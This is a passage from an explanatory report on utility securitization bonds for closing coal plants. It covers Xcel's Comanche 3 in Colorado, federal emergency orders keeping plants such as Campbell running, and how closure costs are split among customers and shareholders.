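These rules protect customers, but they also give utilities less reason to apply. New Mexico's act nearly guaranteed approval of PNM's bonds. A Colorado utility must show that its costs are reasonable, and it may receive terms it did not want. If its application succeeds, it gives up its return on the plant.

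When a utility proposes a long-term supply plan that closes a plant, Colorado Revised Statutes' *Investor-owned utility electric resource planning* separately requires it to present the plan's cost with and without the bonds, in present value. The commission must consider both figures, but it cannot order the utility to apply for the bonds, even if they would be cheaper.

Colorado utilities also had a familiar alternative to the bonds. Before the act existed, the commission had approved early closure for two coal units that Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity provider, owns at the Comanche plant in Pueblo. According to FERC (2019), the federal regulator of wholesale power, the commission moved their closing dates from 2033 and 2035 to 2022 and 2025. It let Xcel record a regulatory asset from September 2018, nine months before the bond law took effect.

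### Comanche 3

The third unit at Comanche is a much larger problem. It opened in 2010 at a cost of $1.3 billion, and Xcel expected it to run until about 2070. If that cost were spread equally over 60 years, customers would have paid off only about a third of it by 2031.

The Colorado Sun reported that by 2022 the unit had also been out of service for more than 800 days in total. Xcel first proposed closing it in 2040, then moved the date to the end of 2034 under pressure, and finally agreed to close it by January 1, 2031.

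The last change was part of a revised settlement over Xcel's supply plan. The first version had guaranteed the company more than $600 million for the unit, according to *CO, Xcel Poised to Lead a Rapid Clean Energy Transition* by NRDC, an environmental group that supported the revision. The revision let Xcel recover only the costs that the commission found prudent. Because the unit was so unreliable, Xcel had some reason to worry about that review.

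Xcel proposed to finance the closure with $732 million of bonds. Of this, $690 million would be for the undepreciated balance, $32 million for cleanup and $10 million for the cost of the bonds.

The table applies the 9% allowed return and 5% bond rate from the earlier example to the $690 million, with payments starting in 2031. The bond rows include the $10 million of bond costs. All rows exclude cleanup costs, which someone has to pay in every case.

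| How customers repay Comanche 3 | First-year payment | Last payment | Total | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, 9% return | $80 million | 2069 | $1,932 million | $1,001 million |
| Regulatory asset over 20 years, 9% return | $97 million | 2050 | $1,342 million | $898 million |
| 20-year bond at 5% | $56 million | 2050 | $1,123 million | $700 million |
| 30-year bond at 5% | $46 million | 2060 | $1,366 million | $700 million |

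On these assumptions, a 20-year bond would save customers $198 million in present value compared with a regulatory asset of the same length. Nobody knows what interest rate the bonds would pay in 2030, and Michigan's experience with Karn shows that a forecast saving can shrink considerably before the bonds are sold.

Xcel's shareholders would give up about $34 million of profit in the first year if they had funded half of the balance and earned 9.75% on it. Under the settlement, they could earn it back by investing in the equipment that replaced Comanche 3. *The Phase I Decision Regarding Public Service 2021 Electric Resource Plan* (2022), a summary by the law firm Davis Graham & Stubbs, reports that Xcel would own at least $690 million of this equipment, or 500 megawatts if it reached that amount first. The commission would still have to find that the equipment was needed and cost-effective.

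The $690 million equals the undepreciated balance. If Xcel invested that much at the same return, its first-year profit would return to its original level. This capital recycling probably helps explain why Xcel volunteered to use bonds for this unit. As the law firm describes the terms, however, Xcel's right to own the replacement does not depend on selling the bonds, so the company could make the new investment and still ask for a regulatory asset.

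In the settlement, Xcel also agreed to keep paying Pueblo County the property tax the county would otherwise lose from 2031 through 2040, minus any tax from new power equipment there. Xcel testified that Comanche 3 would have generated more than $845 million in local taxes had it run until 2070, according to the Pueblo Innovative Energy Solutions Advisory Committee (2024). The bond act's protection is narrower: the financing order must provide for the missing money if local voters have already approved projects that the plant's taxes were going to fund.

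### The commission asks for more analysis

In June 2022, the commission refused to approve the cost of closing Xcel's five remaining coal units, just over $1 billion. Xcel had proposed bonds only for Comanche 3 and wanted to use accelerated depreciation or regulatory assets for the others, at Craig, Hayden and Pawnee.

The commissioners wanted to see the alternatives first. "It is incumbent upon the company to model securitization and other options," said Commissioner John Gavan, who wanted a separate case for the financing. Gwen Farnsworth of Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group that had signed the settlement, worried that a separate case could delay closing the coal plants and buying cleaner replacements.

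In August 2022 the commission still approved closing one Hayden unit in 2027 and the other in 2028, along with Craig. Pawnee would switch from coal to gas by January 2026, and Comanche 3 would close by January 2031. Deciding the closing dates separately avoided the delay Farnsworth feared, but it meant Xcel had permission to close the plants before anyone had settled how customers would pay for them.

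By April 2023, Xcel had a new proposal, backed by several environmental groups and the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate. Xcel would hold the remaining costs of Craig 2, both Hayden units and the coal part of Pawnee as regulatory assets, then refinance them together with Comanche 3's in 2030. Westword's *Public Utilities Commissioners Finally Taking Complaints Over Xcel’s Cost Recovery Seriously* reports that the parties promised to support whichever option had the lowest present value and the smallest effect on bills, unless someone showed a good reason not to.

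Combining the plants in one bond sale saves on fees. RMI's assumptions for Georgia imply that each separate 20-year deal has fixed costs of about $7 million in present value. But if Xcel earned 9% on a regulatory asset that bonds could refinance at 5%, waiting for a combined sale would cost customers an extra $4 million a year for every $100 million of the asset. A separate $100 million sale would therefore recover its fixed costs if it happened about two years before the combined one.

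The four smaller closures accounted for only about $300 million of the 2022 estimate, so waiting until 2030 is reasonable for the plants closing in 2028. Waiting is harder to justify for Pawnee, which was due to stop burning coal more than four years before the sale. The act would let Xcel sell bonds in stages under a single financing order, so it would not need a new case for each sale.

Regulators had set depreciation schedules by how long the equipment could physically last. At the hearing, the commission's chairman, Eric Blank, asked whether they should also consider how long public policy would allow it to run. A shorter schedule for Comanche 3 would have raised bills from 2010 but left a much smaller balance to refinance. Scott Watson of Xcel and the commission's chief economist, Erin O'Neill, both found it hard to say whether that would have been right, but O'Neill thought future cases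 should examine such risks more carefully.

Blank also wanted Xcel to earn a reward if closure costs came in below its estimates and to absorb some of the excess if they came in above. O'Neill warned that this could encourage the company to overestimate the costs. Joseph Pereira, the consumer advocate's deputy director, wanted stricter rules for estimates first.

### The federal loan alternative

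Under the 2023 proposal, Xcel would also consider a loan from the Energy Infrastructure Reinvestment Program, created by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Jack Ihle, an Xcel vice president, told the commission that the company, which had not yet applied, would compare federal and private financing rates when the time came. Xcel does not appear to have received a federal loan for these closures.

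The bonds save money mostly by replacing shareholders' investment, so such a loan would have been a good substitute only if it had replaced most of that investment too, however low its interest rate. If a federal loan replaced only the half of Comanche 3's balance that lenders had funded, at an interest rate one percentage point lower, customers would save about $3.5 million in the first year. Replacing the whole 9% return with a 5% bond would save almost $28 million in interest, return and tax.

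Comanche 3's financing is therefore still undecided. In November 2025 the Colorado Public Utilities Commission confirmed that the unit would retire by January 1, 2031, and approved about 6,000 megawatts of new generation for Xcel's system, including replacements for the unit, according to the commission's *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025). Comanche 3 was out of service at the time because of a major failure in August, so the commission kept Comanche 2 open for another year.

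### The attempt to make the bonds compulsory

Colorado's legislature has to renew the commission periodically, and the state reviews the commission's work beforehand. In the October 2025 review, COPRRR recommended letting the commission order utilities to use the bonds whenever they would lower customers' costs. COPRRR noted that the commission might see a chance to save customers money while examining a utility's rates or plans, but could not act on it unless the utility applied.

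The review also covered gas companies, which are still adding pipes as Colorado shifts away from gas heating. Customers may stop needing those pipes before they have paid for them, so COPRRR wanted the commission to be able to refinance such investments as well.

Legislators put the recommendation into HB26-1326, the bill to renew the commission. Six sections of the original bill dealt with the new power, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Public Utilities Commission* (2026). Clare Valentine of Western Resource Advocates supported the power because utilities "have incentives to avoid securitization". The commission's director, Rebecca White, called it another way to protect customers from the cost of very large future investments. The commission would still have had to find that each bond benefited customers.

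Xcel, labor groups and business groups opposed the provision, according to KUNC's *Bill reauthorizing utilities commission passes, stripped of some contentious provisions* (2026). Robert Kenney, president of Xcel's Colorado business, told a House committee that compulsory bonds could hurt utilities' creditworthiness and make it harder to sell bonds for some upgrades.

This argument is fairly weak for a closed coal plant, because the utility would receive its whole balance in cash and would not be liable for the bonds. It is stronger for working equipment, because shareholders would have less reason to fund the next large investment if the commission could take any of them out of the rate base, and Xcel needs a lot of new equipment. A bill limited to plants that had already closed would have avoided most of this objection.

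Sarah Montalbano of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that state climate policy had created the losses, so forcing utilities to write them down would turn the bonds into "a financial mechanism for implementing legislative policy goals". Colorado's emissions targets did help bring about these closures, and a utility forced to use the bonds would lose a return it had expected to earn. But it would not have to write down its investment, because the bonds would repay the full approved balance.

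*Colorado's PUC Sunset Bill Lost Its Worst Provisions* (Montalbano, 2026) also objects that customers could face a charge for 20 to 30 years. For Comanche 3, even a 30-year bond sold at the end of 2030 would be paid off in 2060, about nine years before customers were due to finish paying for the unit. The objection is stronger if the commission would otherwise have chosen a 20-year regulatory asset. In the table, the 30-year bond costs slightly more in total than the regulatory asset, though less in present value.

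The bill's sponsors removed the power on the House floor on May 9, four days before the session had to end. The Sum & Substance's *Sponsors heed business and utilities’ pleas, make changes to PUC reauthorization bill* (2026) describes the change as one of several concessions to utilities and business groups. The House passed the bill 43 to 22, the Senate passed it 25 to 10, and the governor signed it on May 29.

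The sponsors had also removed a power to make utilities hire outside contractors for customer programs such as rebates. Lawmakers restored that power before final passage, with protections for organized labor, but did not restore the bond power. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1326 Fiscal Note* (2026), which summarizes the enacted law, lists the contractor power and does not mention bonds.

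Xcel can therefore still decide whether to apply for Comanche 3's bonds, but the commission has some influence over that choice. It can examine whether the costs were prudent and decide what return to allow if Xcel keeps the balance as a regulatory asset. If it allowed only 5%, the present value of customers' payments would fall from $898 million to $690 million, slightly less than with the bonds. Xcel would probably challenge such a low return. If it lost, it would have a good reason to apply for the bonds, since it could collect the $690 million at once instead of over 20 years.

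## Whether the bonds made coal plants close earlier

Colorado's utilities have closed coal units, and agreed to close others, without selling bonds to pay for the closures. Utilities therefore do not always need the bonds to close a plant, and the bonds may not have made any plant close earlier. That depends on whether each plant would have closed on the same date without them.

The bonds can affect a closure in three ways. The prospect of selling them may persuade a utility to close a plant it would otherwise have kept running. If the utility had already decided to close the plant, the bonds may just lower what customers pay for the closure, without reducing how much coal the plant burns. Or they may make a planned closure politically acceptable, because smaller bill increases and money for laid-off workers can win over people who would otherwise block or delay it.

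### Closure dates and bond dates

A utility may close a plant because it expects to sell bonds later, so the bonds could still have influenced a closure that came before the sale. A better test is whether the utility was already planning the closure when state law first allowed the bonds. The table includes the "Classic 7", the old Michigan coal units that Consumers Energy refinanced in 2014.

| Plant | Closure planned by | Law in place since | Plant closed | Bonds sold |
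|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic 7, Michigan | 2011 | 2000 | April 2016 | July 2014 |
| Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin | November 2017 | 2004 | April 2018 | May 2021 |
| Asbury, Missouri | 2019 | 2021 | March 2020 | January 2024 |
| River Rouge, Michigan | 2016 | 2000 | 2021 | March 2022 |
| St. Clair and Trenton Channel, Michigan | 2016 | 2000 | 2022 | 2023 |
| San Juan, New Mexico | 2017 | 2019 | September 2022 | November 2023 |
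| Karn 1 and 2, Michigan | 2018 | 2000 | 2023 | December 2023 |
| A.B. Brown, Indiana | 2020 | 2021 | October 2023 | June 2023 |
| Rush Island, Missouri | December 2021 | July 2021 | October 2024 | December 2024 |

The owners of Asbury, San Juan and A.B. Brown planned to close them before the bonds were available. Asbury is the clearest case because it shut a year before Missouri passed its law. The planned closure of A.B. Brown seems to have led to Indiana's law, which RMI describes as a pilot program designed specifically for that plant. CenterPoint, the plant's owner, estimated that the bonds would save customers $60 million.

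PNM's plans for San Juan also predate New Mexico's Energy Transition Act. In its July 2017 long-term supply plan, PNM concluded that customers would save money if it left the plant in 2022, when the coal contract ran out. The Act came almost two years later, so although it changed the terms on which PNM left, it probably didn't change the date.

According to RMI, PNM was also willing to leave the coal plant without owning any of the approved replacement projects. Capital recycling, the usual way to make up for a utility's lost profit, therefore can't have attracted PNM much, at least for power plants.

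New Mexico's law may have made the closure easier to accept. It funded severance and training, and the approved replacements included $447 million of solar and battery projects in the school district that would lose tax revenue from the San Juan plant. But PNM had decided to close the plant before any of this, and the city of Farmington still tried to keep it running.

Michigan and Wisconsin had their laws long before these closures, so the dates alone can't rule out that the laws influenced them. The utilities' first proposals are better evidence. In 2018, Consumers Energy proposed closing Karn in 2023 and continuing to collect the plant's remaining cost through ordinary rates. Environmental and consumer groups objected, and the settlement replaced ordinary rates with bonds but kept the 2023 date. In Detroit, DTE announced its closures in 2016, about five years before it applied for bonds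 for River Rouge.

In Wisconsin, bonds can hardly have caused the Pleasant Prairie coal plant to close, because We Energies closed it in 2018 and didn't agree to use them until November 2020, more than two years later. The utility had first proposed to recover the plant's remaining balance through rates. It then agreed to refinance $100 million with bonds, which RMI expected to save customers $40 million over 15 years. State law allowed bonds only for the plant's pollution controls, so customers still had to pay off the rest through regular rates.

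Rush Island is the plant most likely to have closed because of the bonds. Missouri's governor signed the bond law in July 2021. In August a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Ameren to install pollution controls at the plant, and in December Ameren chose to close it instead. A utility normally has a reason to prefer the controls, because it can earn a return on them. The new law may have affected the decision by giving Ameren a fairly safe way to recover its remaining investment in the plant if it closed. But the sequence of events would also fit if Ameren chose closure because it doubted that the commission would let it charge customers for equipment that a court had ordered after a violation.

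None of these cases clearly shows that the bonds made a plant close earlier. For most of the plants, the bonds lowered the cost of a closure the owner had already planned. They may have helped politically at Karn, where they were part of a settlement with groups that had opposed the original terms.

The table can't settle the question, because it includes only plants that closed and received bonds, and leaves out any whose owners considered bonds but decided to keep burning coal. It also can't show whether the owners would have kept to their closure plans without bonds. Utilities often postpone closures, and the prospect of bonds might have stopped some of these owners from changing their minds. Colorado's Comanche 3 could eventually provide better evidence, because the settlement that proposed its bonds also moved its closure forward by four years. But the same settlement promised Xcel new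 investment, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the bonds.

### Comparing states

No published study appears to have compared coal closures in states with and without these laws. The closest evidence is a 2022 count by RMI. The ten states that then allowed bonds for coal closures had nearly 50 gigawatts of coal capacity. Utilities had closed and refinanced 2.7 gigawatts of it and proposed to do the same with another 13. Over 12 gigawatts were due to close across the country in 2022 alone, so most coal plants evidently close without bonds. The count does not show how many plants in those ten states would have closed without the laws.

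A better comparison is possible because utilities report planned closing dates to the federal Energy Information Administration every year. A researcher could measure how much those dates changed after a state passed its law, and compare that with the change in other states over the same period. If the dates became earlier by two more years in the states with new laws than in the others, the laws would be a plausible cause.

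Even that result would be hard to trust. Legislators in Indiana and New Mexico wrote their laws around plants that the owners already intended to close, so a researcher could mistake those planned closures for an effect of the laws. Several of the other laws date from 2021, just before gas prices jumped and forecasts of electricity demand rose. With only about ten states to study, a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of the laws from everything else that changed.

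*Using Securitization to Unlocking Benefits for Customers, Utilities, and the State Economy*, an advocacy paper in the Missouri commission's files that seems to date from 2017, describes the bonds as a tool that "does not force the closure of any plants". It estimates that they could help replace up to 7,500 megawatts of uneconomic coal in Missouri. Asbury and Rush Island, the two plants refinanced so far, had a combined capacity of about 1,400 megawatts.

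### Federal orders to stay open

The federal government can also stop a planned closure at the last moment. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the US Department of Energy to order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. Until 2025 the department issued these orders for short crises such as wartime blackouts and extreme weather, but it now also issues them to keep coal plants from closing.

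Consumers Energy planned to close J.H. Campbell, a large coal plant in western Michigan, on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. It had agreed to close the plant early without bonds because regulators let it keep the remaining cost as a regulatory asset. It had also arranged replacement power, including a 1,200-megawatt gas plant at Covert that it bought in 2023, according to CMS Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep Campbell available, and the department has renewed the order about every 90 days since.

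The department did the same with Craig 1, a Colorado coal unit that was due to close at the end of 2025. Xcel's Colorado utility is one of the unit's five owners. The latest Craig 1 order listed in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) runs from September 27 to December 25, 2026.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle reported in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (2026) that the decision was unanimous and the first court defeat for these orders.

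The court relied partly on where the emergency power appears in the statute. It comes after provisions that let utilities plan their supply together and let states or utilities ask federal regulators to order a power company to connect to others or sell them electricity, so the court concluded that Congress meant it as a last resort. States have also decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close. The department may therefore step in only when a shortage threatens substantial harm and requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. Michigan's commission and MISO, the regional grid operator, had already examined Campbell's closure and approved it.

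The court vacated the order (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 13, while that request was pending, the department issued a seventh order, which keeps Campbell available until February 12, 2027. The Associated Press described this as defying the court (Daly 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The ruling concerned only the first order, which had expired in August 2025, but its reasoning seems to apply to the later ones too.

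The two sides also disagree about whether the region needed the plant. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) notes that MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of the 69 days from June 11 to August 18, 2025, and the department used those alerts to justify keeping Campbell open. Environmental groups answer that there is no evidence the plant ever prevented an outage. The alerts show that supplies were often tight, which makes an extra plant useful, but not that customers would have lost power without it.

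### What Campbell costs, and who pays

Consumers had spent more than $300 million on keeping Campbell open by November 2026, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). That figure appears to subtract the plant's revenue from selling power. Utility Dive reported that Campbell cost $164 million to run from May 23 to September 30, 2025, and brought in $94 million. It gave the net cost as $80 million, although those figures leave $70 million. The net cost was therefore between $530,000 and $610,000 a day. At that rate, it would have reached roughly $290 million to $330 million by mid-November 2026. The full running cost would have been more than twice as much.

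The plant generated about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026). If the net cost averaged $555,000 a day in those months, each megawatt-hour cost nearly $60 more than the plant earned by selling it.

Consumers does not intend its own customers to pay the whole cost, because the department ordered the plant to run for the benefit of the whole region. According to VectorShift, an automated summary of the company's earnings call, FERC approved an arrangement under which customers in nine states share the net cost and Michigan customers get refunds for what they have already paid. "We're trying our best to make sure that Michigan customers are held harmless," said Rejji Hayes, the chief financial officer of Consumers' parent company. Kiefer reported in *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping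 Michigan coal plant open* (2026) that Wisconsin customers alone faced an estimated $117 million over several years.

It is too early to say whether the ruling will spare customers the cost. When the court ruled, FERC was still considering how Consumers should recover its costs, and Consumers had joined the lawsuit to protect its right to recover them. If customers don't have to pay for an unlawful order, Consumers' shareholders might have to, even though the company wanted to close the plant.

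FERC took a similar regional approach to Centralia, a coal plant in Washington State. In October 2026 it decided that only utilities in the Northwest should pay for one 90-day order, which cost nearly $20 million, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects 202(c) coal plant cost recovery* (2026). The utilities owe the money even though the unit produced no power, because the order required it to be available.

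### Whether bonds protect a closure

None of the plants in the table appears on the department's list of orders from late March to mid-November 2026. The coal plants on the list are Campbell, Craig, Centralia, Schahfer and Culley in Indiana, and Stanton in Florida. The department has to renew these orders about every 90 days, so the list should include any plant it ordered to stay open in 2025 and was still keeping open.

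This is not evidence that bonds protect a closure, because every plant in the table had shut before the department issued its first Campbell order in May 2025. CenterPoint, which owns Culley, also owned A.B. Brown and closed it in 2023. If it had scheduled Brown to close in 2025 instead, the bonds would have given the department no legal reason to let the plant close.

The law behind the bonds protects the payments to investors but does not ensure that the plant closes. If a refinanced plant had to stay open, customers would keep paying the securitization charge and might also have to cover the plant's operating losses. They would get some electricity from the plant but lose much of the saving from cheaper replacement power that had helped justify closing it.

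The bonds can make a closure harder to reverse if they also pay for demolition. PNM's bonds for San Juan did, and the company demolished the plant's smokestacks in 2024, so an emergency order could not now bring the plant back quickly.

### State extensions and rising demand

States also postpone closures themselves. In November 2025, Xcel, the Colorado commission's staff, the state energy office and the consumer advocate jointly asked to keep Comanche 2 open for another year, until the end of 2026, and the commission agreed.

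Xcel Energy's *Step 1* (2026), a report to the commission, attributes the extension to several problems. Peak demand had grown by more than 200 megawatts in five years. The breakdown of Comanche 3 had removed 415 megawatts of dependable capacity. New plants were behind schedule, planners had revised how much capacity they credited to each source of power, and the commission had turned down a gas turbine that Xcel wanted. Xcel did not name a main cause, but the breakdown removed about twice as much capacity as demand growth used up.

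Even with Comanche 3 repaired, Xcel expected to be 445 megawatts short in the summer of 2027 and 424 megawatts short in the winter of 2028. Nine of the 21 projects the commission had originally chosen in an earlier supply plan had failed and needed substitutes. Xcel therefore considered a further extension of Comanche 2 one of its most likely short-term options, and said the Hayden coal units might also help. A utility that wants permission to invest has an incentive to emphasize shortages, but the state's consumer advocate had supported the first extension.

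Demand could soon matter more. Xcel's forecast left out growth from new large customers, and the company thought leaving it out was a mistake. In the Midwest, a survey by MISO and its member states projected a capacity shortage of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, about the capacity of the Campbell plant, and 8.2 gigawatts by 2030. MISO also warned that large new customers were adding to the risk.

In a release carried by Electric Energy Online (2026), the Department of Energy said more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025. The plants under its emergency orders account for only a few gigawatts of that. If the total is right, utilities and state regulators must have postponed most of those closures without a federal order.

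Rising demand both strengthens and weakens the case for the bonds. It gives a utility more new equipment to invest in, so the utility has less reason to keep an old plant for the return it earns. But it also makes the old plant's power harder to replace. When a plant stays open because its replacements are late, refinancing its undepreciated balance will not make it close sooner.

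## Who gains and who pays when a coal plant is bought out

The bonds change who pays for a closure, whether or not they bring it forward. Customers repay the plant's undepreciated balance at a lower interest rate, shareholders give up their return on it, and workers and towns receive whatever the law or a settlement sets aside for them. RMI calls this a "win-win-win", which is accurate if the balance would otherwise have been a regulatory asset earning a full return. If the commission would otherwise have made shareholders absorb the loss, the bonds leave customers worse off by the entire balance. The main dispute is therefore whether shareholders should get all their money back.

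### The case for full repayment

Supporters' first argument for full repayment is that it seems unfair to leave shareholders with the loss. The commission allowed the utility to include the plant's cost in rates and limited the profit shareholders could earn on it. If coal had stayed cheap, customers would have received most of the benefit through lower prices.

But regulators' approval of a plant has never guaranteed that its owner will recover the cost. In *Colorado's Energy Impact Assistance Act Is Short-sighted*, Sanzillo (2019) reads the Supreme Court's 1945 decision in *Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission*, about a San Francisco streetcar company losing riders to other transport, to mean that regulators do not have to raise prices to rescue an uneconomic business. Sanzillo was finance director at IEEFA, a research institute that favors a shift away from coal. The precedent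 fits an old plant that cheaper gas and wind have undercut, but it fits less well when state climate policy closes a plant that was still worth running, because then the state caused the loss.

The other argument is that a disallowance would make future capital more expensive. NC Energy Regulatory Process raises this risk but gives no figures, so the estimate here is a rough one. Suppose a utility has a $10 billion rate base, half of it funded by shareholders, and the commission disallows the $500 million balance from the earlier example. Customers would avoid bond payments of $48.2 million a year for 15 years. If shareholders then demanded a return about 0.7 percentage points higher, customers would pay as much in extra profit and income tax as they saved each year. An increase of that size is possible after a large disallowance, but it would have to last for 15 years to cancel the whole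 saving.

Sanzillo thinks utilities can absorb such losses. He notes that Xcel had an A- credit rating at the end of 2018, and that rating agencies considered unsubsidized coal closures good for a company's credit. His two examples, Vistra and JEA, are weak evidence, though. Vistra sold its power in competitive markets, and JEA is a city-owned Florida utility with no shareholders, so neither shows how investors would react if a commission refused to repay a regulated company. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis support his view better. If commissions already allow higher returns than shareholders need, they can probably impose some losses before investors stay away.

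### The case against it

Comanche 3 is the obvious example of a bad investment. Xcel built it while other companies were canceling coal plants, and Sanzillo reports that critics had warned Xcel of the risks. He thinks a buyer would almost certainly pay far less than the plant's book value. Paying Xcel that full value would put the whole cost of the mistake on customers.

Full repayment could also encourage bad investments in the future. Utilities already have a reason to overinvest, and the risk of a disallowance is one of the few things that discourage them. Suppose a utility is considering a $1 billion plant. It sees a 20% chance that the plant will close early with $500 million still owed, and expects that the commission would then disallow half of that amount, so its expected loss is $50 million. A law that guarantees full repayment removes this loss but lets the utility keep the profit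 from the years when the plant runs.

The size of this effect depends on how often commissions would refuse to let utilities recover their costs. If they rarely do so without clear management errors, as Lehr and O'Boyle suggest, the guarantee changes little. The bonds also pay shareholders less than ordinary cost recovery does, because they end the return on the plant. A guarantee cannot influence an investment that a utility has already made, but it could lead utilities to expect the same treatment for whatever they build next.

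Sanzillo would limit that expectation by confining the bonds to coal closures and adding an expiry date, or a cap on the number of applications or the total amount. He was criticizing an early bill, not the act Colorado passed. But the act's current text also covers other kinds of projects, so it does not settle his concern.

His paper cites research finding that most businesses given tax breaks would have made the same decisions without them, and concludes that the bonds won't speed up closures. That is in tension with his warning about overbuilding, since utilities that respond so little to money are also less likely to overbuild because of it. The research does support his complaint that customers may be paying for a closure that would have happened anyway.

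The objection about bargaining power has better evidence. New Energy Economy complained that New Mexico's law let PNM "name its price". NC Energy Regulatory Process rated the commission's role there as weak, noted that PNM used its own method to calculate customer savings, and described the company as one of the bill's main advocates. After the commission refused PNM's application for Four Corners, it could make shareholders absorb part of the plant's cost.

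A commission's bargaining power is limited, however, because a utility that expects only partial repayment can keep the plant running while customers pay down the balance, at $33 million a year in the $500 million example. Sanzillo recognizes this and would combine partial repayment with mandatory closing dates. But a mandate strengthens the shareholders' claim, because the state is then forcing the plant to close.

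Full repayment is easiest to justify when a state orders the closure of a plant that would otherwise have covered its costs, and much harder when the plant was a poor investment from the start. A commission can treat the two cases differently only if the law gives it some discretion over the amount repaid.

### Sharing the loss, and North Carolina's half-balance rule

Sanzillo suggests letting commissions reduce the repayment to reflect how much the plant's market value has fallen. The table compares this with other arrangements for the $500 million balance, using the 9% return, 5% bond rate and 15-year term from the earlier example.

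| Arrangement | Present value of customers' payments, at 5% | What investors give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recovery | $623 million | Nothing |
| Bonds for half, ordinary recovery for the rest | $562 million | The return on half the balance |
| Bonds for the whole balance | $500 million | The return on the whole balance |
| Bonds for 80%, with the rest written off | $400 million | $100 million of capital, and the return |
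| Repayment over 15 years with no return | $346 million | All return and interest while they wait |

North Carolina chose the second arrangement. The General Assembly's *Session Law 2021-165* (2021) required the state commission to write rules for refinancing subcritical coal plants (an older, less efficient type) that closed early to meet the state's carbon targets. Bonds would cover 50% of the remaining balance, and the utility would recover the other half through rates.

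Customers still repaid the full balance under this rule, which split only the saving from refinancing. Customers got half the saving, and shareholders kept their return on the half of the balance that was not refinanced. NCSEA's *North Carolina House Bill 951*, from a clean-energy association, estimated that utilities would refinance about $1 billion under the rule, leaving roughly another $1 billion earning the full return. Refinancing that as well would have saved customers about $246 million in present value, on the table's assumptions.

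The utility could also choose not to use the bonds. The commission's rule, as Justia published it in 2024, barred the commission from requiring them and let the utility abandon a sale even after receiving a financing order.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2025-78* (2025), enacted in July 2025 over the governor's veto, raised the limit to 100% of the balance. Customers would benefit if utilities used the bonds, because refinancing the whole balance saves twice as much as refinancing half. But the law also requires the commission to compare the bonds with recovery over at least five years at the utility's full cost of capital, "without additional modification or reductions", and the bonds have to beat that alternative. The commission therefore cannot use the comparison that Missouri's consumer advocate wanted, in which a closed plant earns no return.

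The commission still cannot order a utility to use the bonds, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 266 (2025-2026)* (2025). The same law repealed the state's 2030 target for cutting power-plant emissions by 70%. Duke Energy, the state's main electric utility, now wants to delay some of its coal closures, according to NCSEA's *Analyzing Duke Energy’s 2025/26 Proposed Carbon Plan*.

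### Today's customers and later ones

Today's customers usually gain from the bonds if the old plant's cost is removed from their rates when the new charge begins. Sanzillo warned that Colorado's bill handled the two changes in separate proceedings, so customers could pay more in between. PNM's customers later had much the same problem at San Juan. Colorado's final act lets the commission require both changes at once.

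The charge on customers' bills can be modest. Sanzillo calculated that refinancing about $2 billion, nearly all of Xcel's remaining investment in Colorado steam plants, would cost customers 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour over 30 years at 3% interest. At 5%, the charge would be about 0.45 cents, or $3 a month for a household using 658 kilowatt-hours. He also objected that households with rooftop solar could not avoid the charge, which would make solar panels less attractive.

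Bonds that last longer than the recovery they replace shift costs to later customers. In the $500 million example, customers pay 42% of the total in the first five years under ordinary 15-year recovery, but only 20% with a 25-year bond. With the bond, customers in years 16 to 25 bear about a quarter of the cost in present value.

The San Juan plant closed in 2022, but roughly half of the payments fall due after 2035. Some of the people who will make those payments have not yet moved to New Mexico or opened an electricity account. They will benefit from cleaner air and, if the closure was a good decision, cheaper power. But they will have used none of the plant's electricity, and they had no say in the financing order.

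Ordinary recovery can also burden later customers. Customers were originally due to keep paying for Comanche 3 until about 2070. But a future commission could reduce the return on a regulatory asset or find a cheaper way to pay it off, while it can't cut an irrevocable bond charge. If several costs rise at once, the commission has to find any relief for customers elsewhere on the bill. Sanzillo quotes a 2008 warning from the rating agency Standard & Poor's that regulators under such pressure may disallow or postpone other spending.

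He also points to Long Island, where a public power authority took on about $7 billion of debt in 1998 in a bailout connected with the Shoreham nuclear plant, which never entered permanent commercial service. The authority promised to repay the debt within 25 to 30 years, but after refinancing, the last payment is due in 2041. This shows that a repayment period can grow after the original decision, though it doesn't prove that customers lost money, because refinancing can lower the interest rate.

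### Virginia's bonds for fuel

Virginia has used the bonds for fuel costs, which have a much weaker case for long-term borrowing. In September 2026 the state commission let Dominion Energy issue bonds for about $922 million of fuel costs that the company had not yet collected from customers. It was the second such approval since 2023 (Paullin 2026, *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization*). Customers will pay over seven years instead of the usual 12 months.

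Utilities normally earn no profit on fuel costs or storm repairs, so these bonds save customers little or no shareholder return. At an illustrative 5% interest rate, Dominion's customers would pay $159 million a year and about $1.12 billion in all, including $193 million of interest. That is more than the $922 million they would otherwise pay in a single year, but spreading out the payments matters a great deal to a household with no savings.

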